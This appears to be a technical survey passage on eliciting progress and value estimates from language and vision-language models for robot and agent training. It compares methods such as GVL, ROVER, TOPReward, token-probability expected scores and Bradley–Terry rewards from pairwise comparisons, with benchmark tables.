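4. Have the model describe each frame and then give a percentage from 0 to 100. Its earlier answers stay in the context, which helps it keep the numbers consistent.
5. Put the percentages back into the order of the video.

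The shuffling counters the bias towards steadily rising progress. Ma and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from training on ordered video, where the order of the frames is a useful cue. The first frame stays fixed because many videos also make sense in reverse. For example, if a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf is played backwards, the robot appears to take the cup down.

Ablations support GVL's two main choices, scoring frames together and shuffling them. On RT-1, a large collection of robot demonstrations, GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average value-order correlation (VOC) of 0.74. VOC fell to −0.08 when the model scored each frame separately. Without shuffling, VOC was high for both successes and failures, even when the prompt described the wrong task. With shuffling, the correct description gave the highest VOC for 9 of 13 tasks.

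GVL did worse on 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, including folding a dress and removing gears from a board, with a median VOC of only 0.12. When the prompt included one shuffled demonstration of the same task with the correct percentages, the median rose to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task also helped, as did examples from other tasks, though to a lesser extent. An example shows the model how the scale works, which may be unclear from instructions alone.

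Ma and colleagues also propose using VOC to measure the quality of recordings, since GVL scored low on collections with blocked camera views or aimless movement. But the scores also depend on the model. For RoboNet, a collection of exploratory robot movements, average VOC was −0.85 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.24 with GPT-4o. Refusals and badly formatted answers count as −1, so a low average does not necessarily mean that the recordings are poor.

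The percentages had some practical uses. Treating a VOC above 0.5 as a sign of success classified 71% of simulated attempts correctly, compared with 62% for asking the same kind of model directly whether the attempt succeeded. Ma and colleagues also trained robots to imitate demonstrations, giving more weight to steps after which GVL's estimate rose. Over seven real tasks with ten trials each, this improved performance on four, worsened it on two and made no difference on one. The two tasks that got worse had the lowest VOC, 0.09 and 0.19. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with poor estimates misleading training.

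### Fewer frames, in order

Shuffling does not solve the problem for attempts that go wrong. In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) tested GVL on 543 simulated videos of 27 kitchen tasks. They inserted random movements into expert demonstrations to produce failures of varying severity. They calculated progress from distances in the simulator, such as from the gripper to an object or from the object to its destination.

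For nearly expert attempts, GVL's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 or more with this reference in most groups of tasks, but for incomplete attempts they were far from it. GVL's percentages correlated with the frame number about as strongly in videos with many mistakes as in videos with few. The same was true of a version that showed the model all frames in order.

The model's descriptions of the frames contained the same kind of error. Schroeder and colleagues used the descriptions to answer questions such as whether the robot had picked up an object. GVL's descriptions mentioned nearly every event that had happened, but only 20% to 50% of the events they mentioned had occurred. Errors were most likely when the robot had strayed from the expert's path and the context contained more than ten frames.

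ROVER instead shows the model the frames in their natural order, at most three at a time: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the new one. The earlier frames come with the descriptions the model wrote for them. The model can also divide a task into subtasks, for example grasping the cheese and then placing it in the cabinet. Progress on each subtask is scored separately, up to 100%, and can be negative if the robot is worse off than when it started. A robot halfway through the second of two subtasks has an overall progress of 75%.

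ROVER's estimates followed the reference more closely, especially in failed attempts. Their correlation with the frame number fell as mistakes became more common, as it should. In ablations, the three-frame window alone matched or beat GVL on short tasks, and the division into subtasks brought further gains on longer ones. ROVER's computation also grows linearly with the length of the video, rather than quadratically, as it does when every frame stays in the context.

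The wording of the prompt does not explain the difference. Schroeder and colleagues wrote in the prompts for both methods that the robot might have any level of skill and that percentages could be negative, but GVL still missed many failures. Limiting the model's input worked better than adding these instructions.

The test calculates reference progress as an equally weighted sum over subtasks. ROVER builds its estimate the same way, which favours it and could account for part of its lead on tasks with several subtasks. But ROVER also made fewer errors in describing the frames, and that result does not depend on how the reference combines subtasks. However, if ROVER divides a task into subtasks badly, the mistake distorts every percentage that follows.

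Developers of trained value models use related remedies. *RynnValue* (2026) trains a model on shuffled frames with varying time gaps between them. It also denies the model access to its earlier value estimates, because the model could otherwise continue a smooth curve without using the new frame. GVL, by contrast, keeps earlier estimates visible for consistency.

Even after Liu and colleagues deleted the timestamps from the videos they gave to TOPReward, its scores still tended to rise as a recording played backwards.

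Real mistakes are harder to score than reversed videos, even for GPT-6.1 Sol, which handled reversed videos well. Liu and colleagues also tested whether scores fall when a robot makes an error, rise while it tries to correct the error, and then rise further if the correction works or fall if it doesn't. The table gives the combined scores on their benchmark for three general-purpose models and for Flora, a model that grades task completion. These combined scores can be negative.

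| Model | Following progress | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.0 | 12.8 |
| Flora | 81.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.9 | −2.2 |

Flora's 15.6 was the highest failure and recovery score of any model tested without a demonstration of the task. Part of the test is strict, because an attempt earns credit only if the scores move in the right direction at every stage. Even so, these models are weakest where an agent goes wrong, which is where a training signal most needs to be right.

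### Numbers that are inaccurate

A model can rank states correctly and still give them the wrong scores. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 3,325 images from robot tasks. Each model saw a demonstration of the whole task and a single image from partway through, and had to estimate the percentage completed. Because it had only one image to judge, it could not rely on the order of the frames.

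GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.894 with the reference when the demonstration consisted of images, but their normalized error was 18.9%. When the demonstration was a written list of actions, the correlation fell to 0.558. The list does not show the state after each step, so the model must infer, for example, whether an earlier action has already emptied the pot.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a more structured prompt. The model first picks the step of the demonstration that most resembles the image, then judges whether the image shows a moment before, near or after that step. The table shows results averaged across demonstrations in images and in words.

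| Model | Rank correlation, plain prompt | Rank correlation, structured prompt | Error, plain prompt | Error, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.726 | 0.746 | 21.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.508 | 0.658 | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.271 | 0.396 | 36.5% | 43.3% |
| Intern3.5-VL-38B | 0.400 | 0.377 | 30.8% | 43.6% |

The structured prompt helped the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model considerably and GPT-5 slightly. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it improved the order of the scores but made their values less accurate. That model also declined far more often to answer questions that had answers.

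Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 45,000 examples of the same two-step reasoning. Its correlation rose from 0.202 to 0.770 and its error fell from 39.0% to 17.5%, beating GPT-5 on both measures. The training and test examples came from different tasks but similar robot recordings, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of recordings.

Some questions have no correct percentage, for instance when the image does not belong to the demonstrated task. The models could answer "N/A" in such cases, but most gave a percentage anyway. A training program that receives only the number cannot detect this error.

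### Few distinct scores

Written scores also tend to cluster. In the same experiment, some models answered 0% or 100% to most questions, others reused a few values, and others stayed close to 50%. For one small model, the rank correlation was undefined on the tasks described in words, which happens when all the scores in an attempt are the same.

Offering a wider scale in the prompt does not ensure that a model will use all of it. The models tested by Zhang and colleagues used few of the 101 whole numbers available to them. *SeekJudge* (2026), a system that judges agents operating a computer, sorts steps into nine classes because a true-or-false label cannot rank several attempts beyond pass and fail. But its developers trained the judge on examples of all nine classes rather than only describing the scale in a prompt.

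Ties do the most harm among the best options, where an agent has to choose. *SAGER* (Tao, Lai et al., 2026) describes this problem in product recommendation systems. When a language model scores each candidate separately, the scores fall into a narrow range and several candidates often share the top score. *SAGER* therefore has the model rank the candidates together, which rules out ties but forces the model to order even options it cannot tell apart.

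Li and colleagues' memory method also makes ties less likely, by averaging scores from several similar situations. Another option is to average repeated answers to the same question, but this takes more calls to the model.

A model can write the same score for two actions even when its probabilities favour one of them. Suppose it writes 8 for both. For the first action, it had a 60% chance of writing 8 and a 40% chance of writing 9. For the second, it had a 60% chance of writing 8 and a 40% chance of writing 7. The expected scores are 8.4 and 7.6, but a program that reads only the written scores would treat the actions as equal.

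## Reading the score from token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Reading the score from the probabilities instead of the chosen token breaks most ties without an extra call to the model, but the provider has to make the probabilities available.

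### What a written score leaves out

Suppose a model rates two runs of an agent on a scale from 1 to 5. For run A it gives the token "4" a probability of 0.55 and "5" a probability of 0.45. For run B the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the program always picks the most probable token, both runs get a 4. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

Run A: 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45

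Run B: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1

If the program draws tokens at random instead, a single pair of written scores ties 54% of the time, puts A ahead 40.5% of the time and puts B ahead 5.5% of the time. Averaging many written scores would recover the difference of 0.35, but reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes about 34 scores per run.

*TrustJudge* (2025) states as a theorem that a single written score loses information, because two different distributions, one much less certain than the other, can produce the same score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) proves that the most probable score is also sensitive to how finely the scale is divided. For example, suppose a model gives the levels 1 to 4 the probabilities 0.35, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable score is 1, the lowest. Merging the levels into a lower and an upper half gives probabilities of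 0.4 and 0.6, so the upper half is now more probable. The expected score changes little, from 2.55 to 2.7 if each half counts as its midpoint.

An expected score loses information too. A model that puts all its probability on 3 and a model that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both have an expected score of 3.

Scores that span several tokens are harder to read from token probabilities. A model typically writes "3.8" as three tokens, so the probability of "3" covers every score from 3.0 to 3.9 (*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, 2026). *DistillNote* (2025), which scores summaries of clinical notes, multiplies the probabilities of the two digits to get a probability for each possible score, then takes the weighted average. This can go wrong because the second digit's probabilities are available only for the first digit the model actually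 wrote. If the model is evenly split between 3.9 and 4.1 and writes the 3, the calculation pairs both first digits with a 9 and averages 3.9 and 4.9, which gives 4.4 instead of 4.0. It is safer to give each score level a single token and get decimals from the weighted average, as *Expected Value Alignment* does.

### The expected score and the number of levels

Kwok and colleagues build their general-purpose scoring method on this idea. The score of an attempt τ at a task x is

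R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

Here v_g is the token for level g of a scale with G levels, p is the probability the model gives that token, and φ turns the token into a number. The innermost sum is the expected score. The other two sums average it over C criteria and K repeated evaluations. The scale has 20 levels, which the model writes as letters so that each one is a single token. The model scores two attempts shown side by side in the same prompt, so each score may reflect a comparison with the other attempt.

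To test G's effect, Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 200 attempts at Terminal-Bench V2 tasks and checked how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one. This pairwise accuracy rose from 73.1% at G = 1 to 77.5% at G = 20. A scale with one level would give every attempt the same score, so G = 1 cannot literally mean a one-level scale. The paper also describes the test as varying the number of token probabilities extracted, so G = 1 probably means reading only the most probable token's probability. In that case, the test mostly measures the benefit of using more of the distribution rather than giving the model a finer scale.

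Most of the gain also seems to come from eliminating ties, which Kwok and colleagues don't count as correct when they measure accuracy. With one evaluation, written scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, and expected scores never did. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect attempts divided by the standard deviation of that gap, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, that increase would add less than one percentage point of accuracy, but the reported gain was 4.4 points.

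The improvement was larger on robot videos. Kwok and colleagues used 500 pairs of recordings from RoboRewardBench. In each pair, a robot follows the same instruction but gets further in one recording than in the other. Expected scores from Qwen 3.6 35B identified the better recording in 87.4% of pairs, compared with 70.8% for the same model's written scores. RoboReward-8B, a model trained on robot recordings, reached 81.4%. The 87.4% comes from averaging eight evaluations. A single evaluation gave 81.5%, which reduces the lead over written scores by about a third.

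The method can also bring scores closer to human ratings. RoboReward-8B normally gives a whole number from 1 to 5. Using expected scores averaged over eight evaluations instead reduced its mean absolute error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72.

### What breaking ties buys and costs

Kwok and colleagues examine one pair of attempts at a task called query-optimize, which was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other agent gave up waiting and produced its reference output on a modified copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the flawed check but described it mildly, and it usually gave both attempts the same written score. The table shows the results of 100 evaluations with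 each method.

| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

This comparison varies the number of levels and the use of probabilities separately. Most of the change came from reading the probabilities while keeping the five-level scale, and the finer scale added eight correct answers.

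Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after a tie. If a program has to submit one of the two attempts, tossing a coin for the 88 ties would give about 56 right and 44 wrong overall. The expected scores got 77 right, so the probabilities contained information that the written scores had discarded. But if the program can postpone the decision, the written scores look much better, because they were right all 12 times when the two attempts' scores differed. A developer could treat a tie as a reason to run more tests or ask a stronger model, whereas the expected scores would have chosen the failed attempt 23 times without any warning.

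In training, a tie between two attempts doesn't push the agent towards either, while a wrong order pushes it towards the worse one. If every comparison has equal weight, the number of correct orderings minus wrong ones is 12 for written scores and 54 for expected scores with 20 levels. Expected scores would therefore push the agent more strongly towards the better attempt on this pair. On a pair where the model leans slightly towards the wrong attempt, they would turn ties into repeated errors. One compromise is to treat small gaps between expected scores as ties, using a threshold chosen on pairs whose outcome is known.

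The 23 errors also show that an expected score depends on the reasoning the model writes before scoring. The probabilities describe only the uncertainty that remains after that reasoning. Different reasoning about the same two attempts can change which one scores higher.

### TOPReward and the probability of "True"

The smallest useful scale has two levels. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) asks a model for a yes-or-no verdict and calculates

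p(yes) = (total probability of all "yes" tokens) / (total probability of all "yes" and "no" tokens)

This is the expected score when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The probabilities of several tokens have to be added up because a model may split the probability of one answer across variants such as "Yes" and "YES".

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, turn a question of this kind into a dense signal for robots. They give a vision-language model the recording up to step t, with the frames in their natural order, followed by a statement that it shows a robot completing a certain task. The prompt asks whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability of a single answer:

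r_t = log p("True" | recording up to step t, instruction)

If the probability rises from 1% to 10% and then to 90%, the score goes from −4.6 to −2.3 to −0.1. Repeating the question for longer and longer prefixes gives a curve of scores over the whole attempt. The model never has to write a number. Chen and colleagues suspect that poor handling of numbers, rather than poor understanding of video, makes open models bad at stating completion percentages.

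They chose "True" because, among the tokens they compared, its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. They also tried using the probability of the whole instruction given the video as the score, but this worked less well. They explain that a model shown an apple will assign a high probability to the word "apple" in the instruction, whether or not the robot has peeled the apple.

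Unlike the formula in *Auditing the Judge*, this score does not divide by the combined probability of the two answers. If "True" has a probability of 0.3, "False" has 0.1 and other tokens share the rest, TOPReward uses the 0.3, while dividing would give 0.75. A change in how likely the model is to answer in the expected format can therefore change the score.

The question is also about completion rather than progress or value. In the corridor, the statement that the agent has reached cell 4 is false in cells 0 to 3. A model that was always right and certain would therefore give "True" a probability of 0 until the last step and 1 afterwards, which is a sparse signal. TOPReward's signal is dense only because real models are uncertain and give "True" a somewhat higher probability as the task advances. A more confident model could therefore produce a less useful signal.

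For evaluation, Chen and colleagues rescale each curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. Rescaling requires the finished recording, and it makes attempts incomparable because a failure whose raw score rises only from −6 to −5 also spans 0 to 1. They use the raw score when they need the signal during an attempt.

### TOPReward and written percentages

Chen and colleagues compare their method with Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which the model writes a percentage for each frame in a shuffled set. They use 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings, and 497 successful attempts from their own benchmark, ManiRewardBench. The table gives the value-order correlation (VOC).

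| Backbone | GVL, Open X | TOPReward, Open X | GVL, ManiRewardBench | TOPReward, ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 | −0.003 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 | 0.316 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 0.890 | – | 0.864 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 | – | – |

TOPReward did far better than GVL with the open models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better, including on each of the four groups of robots in ManiRewardBench. The larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, did worse than the smaller one on ManiRewardBench.

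The format of the prompt may explain much of the Gemini result. Developers train chat models on text formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. Chen and colleagues left the template out for the open models, so that "True" directly continued the text of the prompt, but Google's interface always adds one. When the researchers added a template to the open models on three of the robot groups, without changing the content of the question, average VOC fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. On recordings of two-armed robots, the Qwen model's VOC fell to 0.269. Token probabilities therefore depend heavily on formatting that is unrelated to the task.

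The comparison also favours TOPReward because GVL has to recover the order of shuffled frames, while TOPReward receives a recording that gets longer with every question and could get a high VOC just by tracking its length.

### Instructions and reversed recordings

To check that the score doesn't just track elapsed time, Chen and colleagues tested whether it depends on the instruction. They scored recordings of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions, rescaled the resulting grid so that every row and column summed to 1, and averaged the shares for the correct pairs. A score that ignored the instruction would get 0.05. TOPReward got 0.420 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.376 with the 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.149 for Robometer, the trained scorer of robot videos. In a separate test on 150 successful attempts, the average raw score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with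 an instruction from another task, which corresponds to a probability about 29 times lower.

These tests show that TOPReward responds to what the robot is supposed to do, but not that it detects when the robot does it badly. A model can recognize that a recording is about folding a towel without checking whether the towel is folded. The raw scores are also not calibrated. For attempts that had all succeeded, the score was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of only about 19% that the task is complete. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes scores of this type as a semantic prior, not a calibrated measure of progress.

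TOPReward fails on reversed recordings, which are a harder test. Its low Cycle-VOC in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was an early sign of this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, found the same failure on two collections of simulated robot tasks, LIBERO and MetaWorld. In the table, a positive number for reversed recordings means that the scores correctly fell as the robot's work was undone.

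| Method and backbone | LIBERO, forwards | LIBERO, reversed | MetaWorld, forwards | MetaWorld, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.62 | −0.67 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| GVL, GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

TOPReward's scores tended to rise whether recordings were played forward or in reverse. GVL with GPT-5 had nearly the same VOC on forward recordings and did much better on reversed ones. Much of TOPReward's high VOC with open models may therefore reflect the length of the recording, as well as some recognition of the task.

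Evidence is mixed on how well these scores separate successful attempts from failed ones. Chen and colleagues report that a successful attempt outscored a failed one 93.9% of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B and 96.5% with the larger model (ROC-AUC). But their score for this test also used the probability of "False", the change from the start of the attempt to its end, and a second question, answered yes or no. Wu and colleagues found a Kendall correlation between final scores and outcomes of only 0.22 on LIBERO and 0.57 on MetaWorld.

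### Conflicting results for TOPReward

At least five groups have published VOC figures for TOPReward, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. The table shows the results of four groups, three of which used Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Test by | Backbone | Recordings | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (*TOPReward*) | Qwen3-VL-8B | ManiRewardBench | 0.942 |
| Chen and colleagues (*TOPReward*) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Open X-Embodiment, 33 datasets | 0.874 |
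| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | LIBERO | 0.76 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | MetaWorld | 0.62 |
| Kwok and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 | RoboRewardBench | 0.565 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Robometer's own test sets | 0.42 and 0.40 |

The last row comes from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). The first two rows contrast most sharply with Kwok and colleagues' own expected scores, which reached a VOC of 0.966 with the same Qwen 3.6 model and recordings.

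Kwok and colleagues list their version as the probability of "True", while Chen and colleagues use its logarithm. This difference explains little by itself, because VOC depends only on the order of the scores, and taking a logarithm doesn't change that order. The exception is when rounding creates ties. Probabilities of 0.99991 and 0.99999 may both round to 1.0, while their logarithms remain distinct. This could matter, because Kwok and colleagues observed that the probability of "True" often reached 1.0 almost immediately and stayed there.

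Liang and colleagues calculate VOC as a Pearson correlation instead of a rank correlation, so a perfect VOC requires scores to rise in a straight line, not just in the right order. This change probably doesn't explain the drop to about 0.4, because Chen and colleagues also report Pearson correlations for their own tests, and these are 0.856 and 0.915, only slightly below their rank correlations.

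The recordings probably account for some of the differences. Chen and colleagues used successful attempts and a selection of high-quality datasets. The recordings in RoboRewardBench include failed attempts, where even a perfect scorer should have a lower VOC. Yet the trained RoboReward-8B reached 0.877 on the same recordings, so a high result is possible on them.

That leaves the backbone and the prompt format, which look like the more important causes. Scores that saturate at 1.0 are very different from those Chen and colleagues report, which averaged about 19% even for complete, successful recordings. The two groups' models seem to have responded to the prompt differently, and the results for Molmo2 and Gemini already show how much the backbone matters. Adding a chat template alone cut the VOC of Qwen3-VL-8B nearly in half, close to the low results in the table. Running both Qwen models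 on the same recordings, with and without a template, would show how much each factor contributes.

Liu and colleagues independently confirmed the high figures, measuring a VOC of 0.936 for the larger version of TOPReward. But competing methods often score lower when other groups test them. Robometer reached a VOC of 0.92 and 0.94 in tests by its developers, Liang and colleagues, but about 0 in tests by Wu and colleagues before they adapted it to the test environments.

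TOPReward appears to order the frames of successful recordings well with a suitable backbone and prompt, but a backbone or prompt that works in one setting may not work in another. The *TOPReward* page in the documentation for LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot learning software, lists Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as the default backbone. Anyone who replaces it should repeat the checks, including the one with reversed recordings.

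### When the provider hides the probabilities

All of these methods need token probabilities, which many providers restrict. When Kwok and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 returned text without token probabilities. Other providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, often the top 20. That is enough for a scale of 20 single-token levels if the model sticks to the scale. The limit can be a problem for TOPReward early in an attempt, when "True" may be too unlikely to appear in the list.

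Developers can avoid the restriction by using an open model, which gives access to every probability but may judge less well. They can also ask a closed model the same question many times and average the written scores, which approximates the expected score but costs more.

Kwok and colleagues propose combining two models. GPT-5.5 first analyses both attempts in writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash then receives the attempts and this analysis, and the program reads the expected scores from Gemini's probabilities. On pairs from Terminal-Bench V2, a single evaluation of this kind was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the scores that GPT-5.5 wrote itself and 74.7% for Gemini alone, so the stronger model's analysis helped Gemini.

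It is less clear that the probabilities helped. GPT-5.5's written scores tied in 10.9% of comparisons, and Kwok and colleagues count every tie as an error, because they require the correct attempt to score strictly higher. Breaking ties at random would get about half of them right, so the fourth column of the table adds half of the tie rate to the accuracy of the written scores.

| Evaluations averaged | GPT-5.5, written scores | Tie rate | Written scores, ties settled by coin | GPT-5.5 analysis, Gemini expected scores |
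|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Breaking ties at random works as well as using the second model at every number of evaluations. On these pairs, a developer who only needs to choose between two attempts could use GPT-5.5's written scores, break ties at random and skip the call to the second model.

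## Asking a model to compare or rank

A model that gives two actions the same score out of ten may still be able to identify the better one. In pairwise elicitation, the model chooses between two options, and in listwise elicitation, it ranks several. Neither method needs a numerical scale, which removes a common source of error in written scores, but comparisons usually take more queries and introduce errors of their own.

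### What a comparison gains and loses

A model can rank cell 3 above cell 2 in the corridor just by recognizing that cell 3 is closer to the goal, whereas calculating cell 2's value of 0.9 requires the discount factor and the reward. Because a ranking contains no scores, the model also cannot misread the scale or default to a few common numbers. The correct order can still depend on the policy, so a comparison prompt should also specify how the agent acts afterwards.

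Comparing every pair among m options takes m(m − 1)/2 queries, which is 3 for three options, 28 for eight and 190 for twenty. A listwise prompt takes one query, but the model has to consider all the options at once.

Models also tend to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Suppose a model picks action A nine times in ten when A comes first, but only five times in ten when A comes second. Asking in both orders gives A seven wins in ten on average, which removes most of the bias but doubles the number of queries. Randomising the order requires no extra queries, but the bias then cancels only over many comparisons.

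Separate comparisons can also contradict each other. A model may rank moving right above staying still, staying still above moving left, and moving left above moving right. No ranking agrees with all three answers, so a program has to discard one of them or treat the actions as equal.

Finally, a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. In cell 2, the values of right, stay and left are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. If moving left dropped the agent into a pit, the values would be 0.9, 0.81 and 0, and the ranking would be the same. The ranking is enough for choosing an action, but a training method that weights its updates by the advantage can't use it to distinguish a small mistake from a fatal one.

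Comparing answers does not always make a model's judgements more accurate. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters could pick the best of four answers. On average, the models were right 17.3% of the time when they rated each answer separately, 19.7% when they compared pairs and 21.0% when they ranked all four, despite severe position bias in the ranking. All three averages are below the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because some models often failed to give a usable answer within the 512-token limit. The best format also varied by model. Llama 3 8B rose from 15.5% with ratings to 29.1% with listwise ranking, while Qwen3 4B fell from 29.9% to 14.9%.

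### Actions, states and whole answers

A ranking of the actions in one state, which is the kind Q-alignment measures, does not show whether the state itself is promising. For example, moving right ranks first in both cell 0 and cell 3, although the agent is much closer to its reward in cell 3.

A language model can rank states from different points in a task to estimate how promising each one is. A program can then reward the agent for moving to a better state. This works well when the next state shows what an action achieved, as in a grid world, but less well when the effect is delayed or hidden.

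Techniques for ranking whole answers or attempts can also rank shorter pieces of an attempt, such as several possible next turns, so research on them is relevant to dense signals. Ranking only whole answers or attempts does not produce a dense signal, because GRPO would give every step of an answer the same advantage.

### From wins to scores

Reinforcement learning needs numbers, and the usual way to get them from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score σ and assumes that the chance of a winning against b depends only on the gap between their scores:

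P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(σ(a) − σ(b)))

Suppose a language model ranks a above b in a share c of repeated comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the loss

−c ln P(a beats b) − (1 − c) ln P(b beats a)

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when P(a beats b) equals c. Solving for the gap gives

σ(a) − σ(b) = ln(c / (1 − c))

| Wins for a in ten comparisons | Gap between the scores |
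|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 2.20 |
| 10 | no finite value |

If one option wins nine of ten comparisons, the gap between the two scores is ln 9, about 2.2, and an even split gives a gap of 0. If one option wins all ten, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap depends on when training stops and what else limits the scores.

The gaps between scores add up along a chain. If a beats b nine times in ten and b beats c nine times in ten, the gap between a and c is about 4.4, which predicts that a would beat c 81 times in 82, even if nobody has compared them. A limited number of comparisons can therefore produce scores for a whole task. But if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each nine times in ten, all three get the same score, as they would if the language model chose between them at random.

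The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores measures how consistently the language model prefers one option, which can differ from how much better that option is. A model may correctly prefer cell 1 to cell 0 every time, though their values differ by only 0.081. It may also choose inconsistently between two chess moves when one of them loses the game. The scores reflect the size of a difference in value only to the extent that the model makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

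### Rewards from ranked states

*Motif*, by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), is an early form of this approach. A language model supplies preferences, a separate reward model learns to reproduce them, and an agent trains on that model's output. This avoids having the language model judge every step of training, which would be slow and expensive. But such rewards usually need further processing, such as the filtering used in *Motif*, and the right settings can vary by task.

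Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, tried to avoid this processing by changing how the agent uses the scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of consecutive states from the environment at random.
2. Describe each pair in words and ask a language model which state is closer to completing the task.
3. Train a small neural network on the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that it can score any state.
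4. Train the agent with the change in score as its reward, r = σ(new state) − σ(previous state).

The corridor shows why the last step matters. Suppose that for every pair of neighbouring cells, a model picks the one nearer the goal nine times in ten. Cells 0 to 4 then get scores of about 0, 2.2, 4.4, 6.6 and 8.8. If the score is the reward, an agent in cell 3 gets 8.8 once for moving to the goal, which ends the episode, but 6.6 at every step for staying. With γ at 0.9, staying forever gives a discounted return of 66. If the reward is instead the change in score, the agent gets 0 for staying, 2.2 for moving right and −2.2 for moving left.

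The change in score resembles the shaping formula with γ set to 1, but here it replaces the task's reward, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. Without discounting, the agent would earn 8.8 by any route to the goal, even one with detours. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract a small penalty for each step or discount later rewards. In a test with accurate rankings, the size of the penalty affected performance much less when the reward was the change in score than when it was the score itself.

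The method is mainly meant to limit the damage from unreliable answers. If the language model picks cell 2 and cell 3 equally often, their scores end up close together, and the agent gets almost no reward for moving from one to the other. Lin and colleagues prove that the scores of two states converge as the model's answers about them approach an even split. They also tested this on a grid world with two locked doors. When they made the rankings inconsistent in one block of the map, scores outside it still rose along the route to the goal, but making all the rankings inconsistent flattened the scores everywhere.

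This protects the agent from inconsistent answers, but not from consistently wrong ones. If a model prefers the worse of two states nine times in ten, it produces a gap of 2.2 in the wrong direction, and more queries will give about the same gap.

The wording of the prompt could cause a consistent error of this kind. The example prompt for balancing a pole shows the earlier state first, then asks whether the transition to the later one is good. A model biased towards "yes" would approve both a move from cell 2 to cell 3 and the move back. If both moves appear equally often in the sample, the bias cancels out and the scores are equal. But some steps, such as breaking an object, are hard to undo. A sample would contain these mostly in one direction, so the same bias would make them look like progress.

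### Results in grid worlds and robot simulations

Lin and colleagues tested four language models in three grid worlds, where the agent had to find keys and reach a target behind zero, one or two locked doors, with one key for each door. They first measured how often each model and the trained score ranked two consecutive states correctly.

| Language model | No doors: model / score | One door: model / score | Two doors: model / score |
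|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% / 98% | 89% / 97% | 90% / 96% |
| Mixtral | 76% / 89% | 65% / 74% | 60% / 66% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69% / 77% | 54% / 55% | 58% / 66% |

The trained score was usually more accurate than the language model whose rankings it was trained on. The network fits thousands of comparisons at once, so an isolated mistake has little effect when comparisons of similar states contradict it. With Llama-3 8B and one door, the rankings were close to random, and training hardly improved on them.

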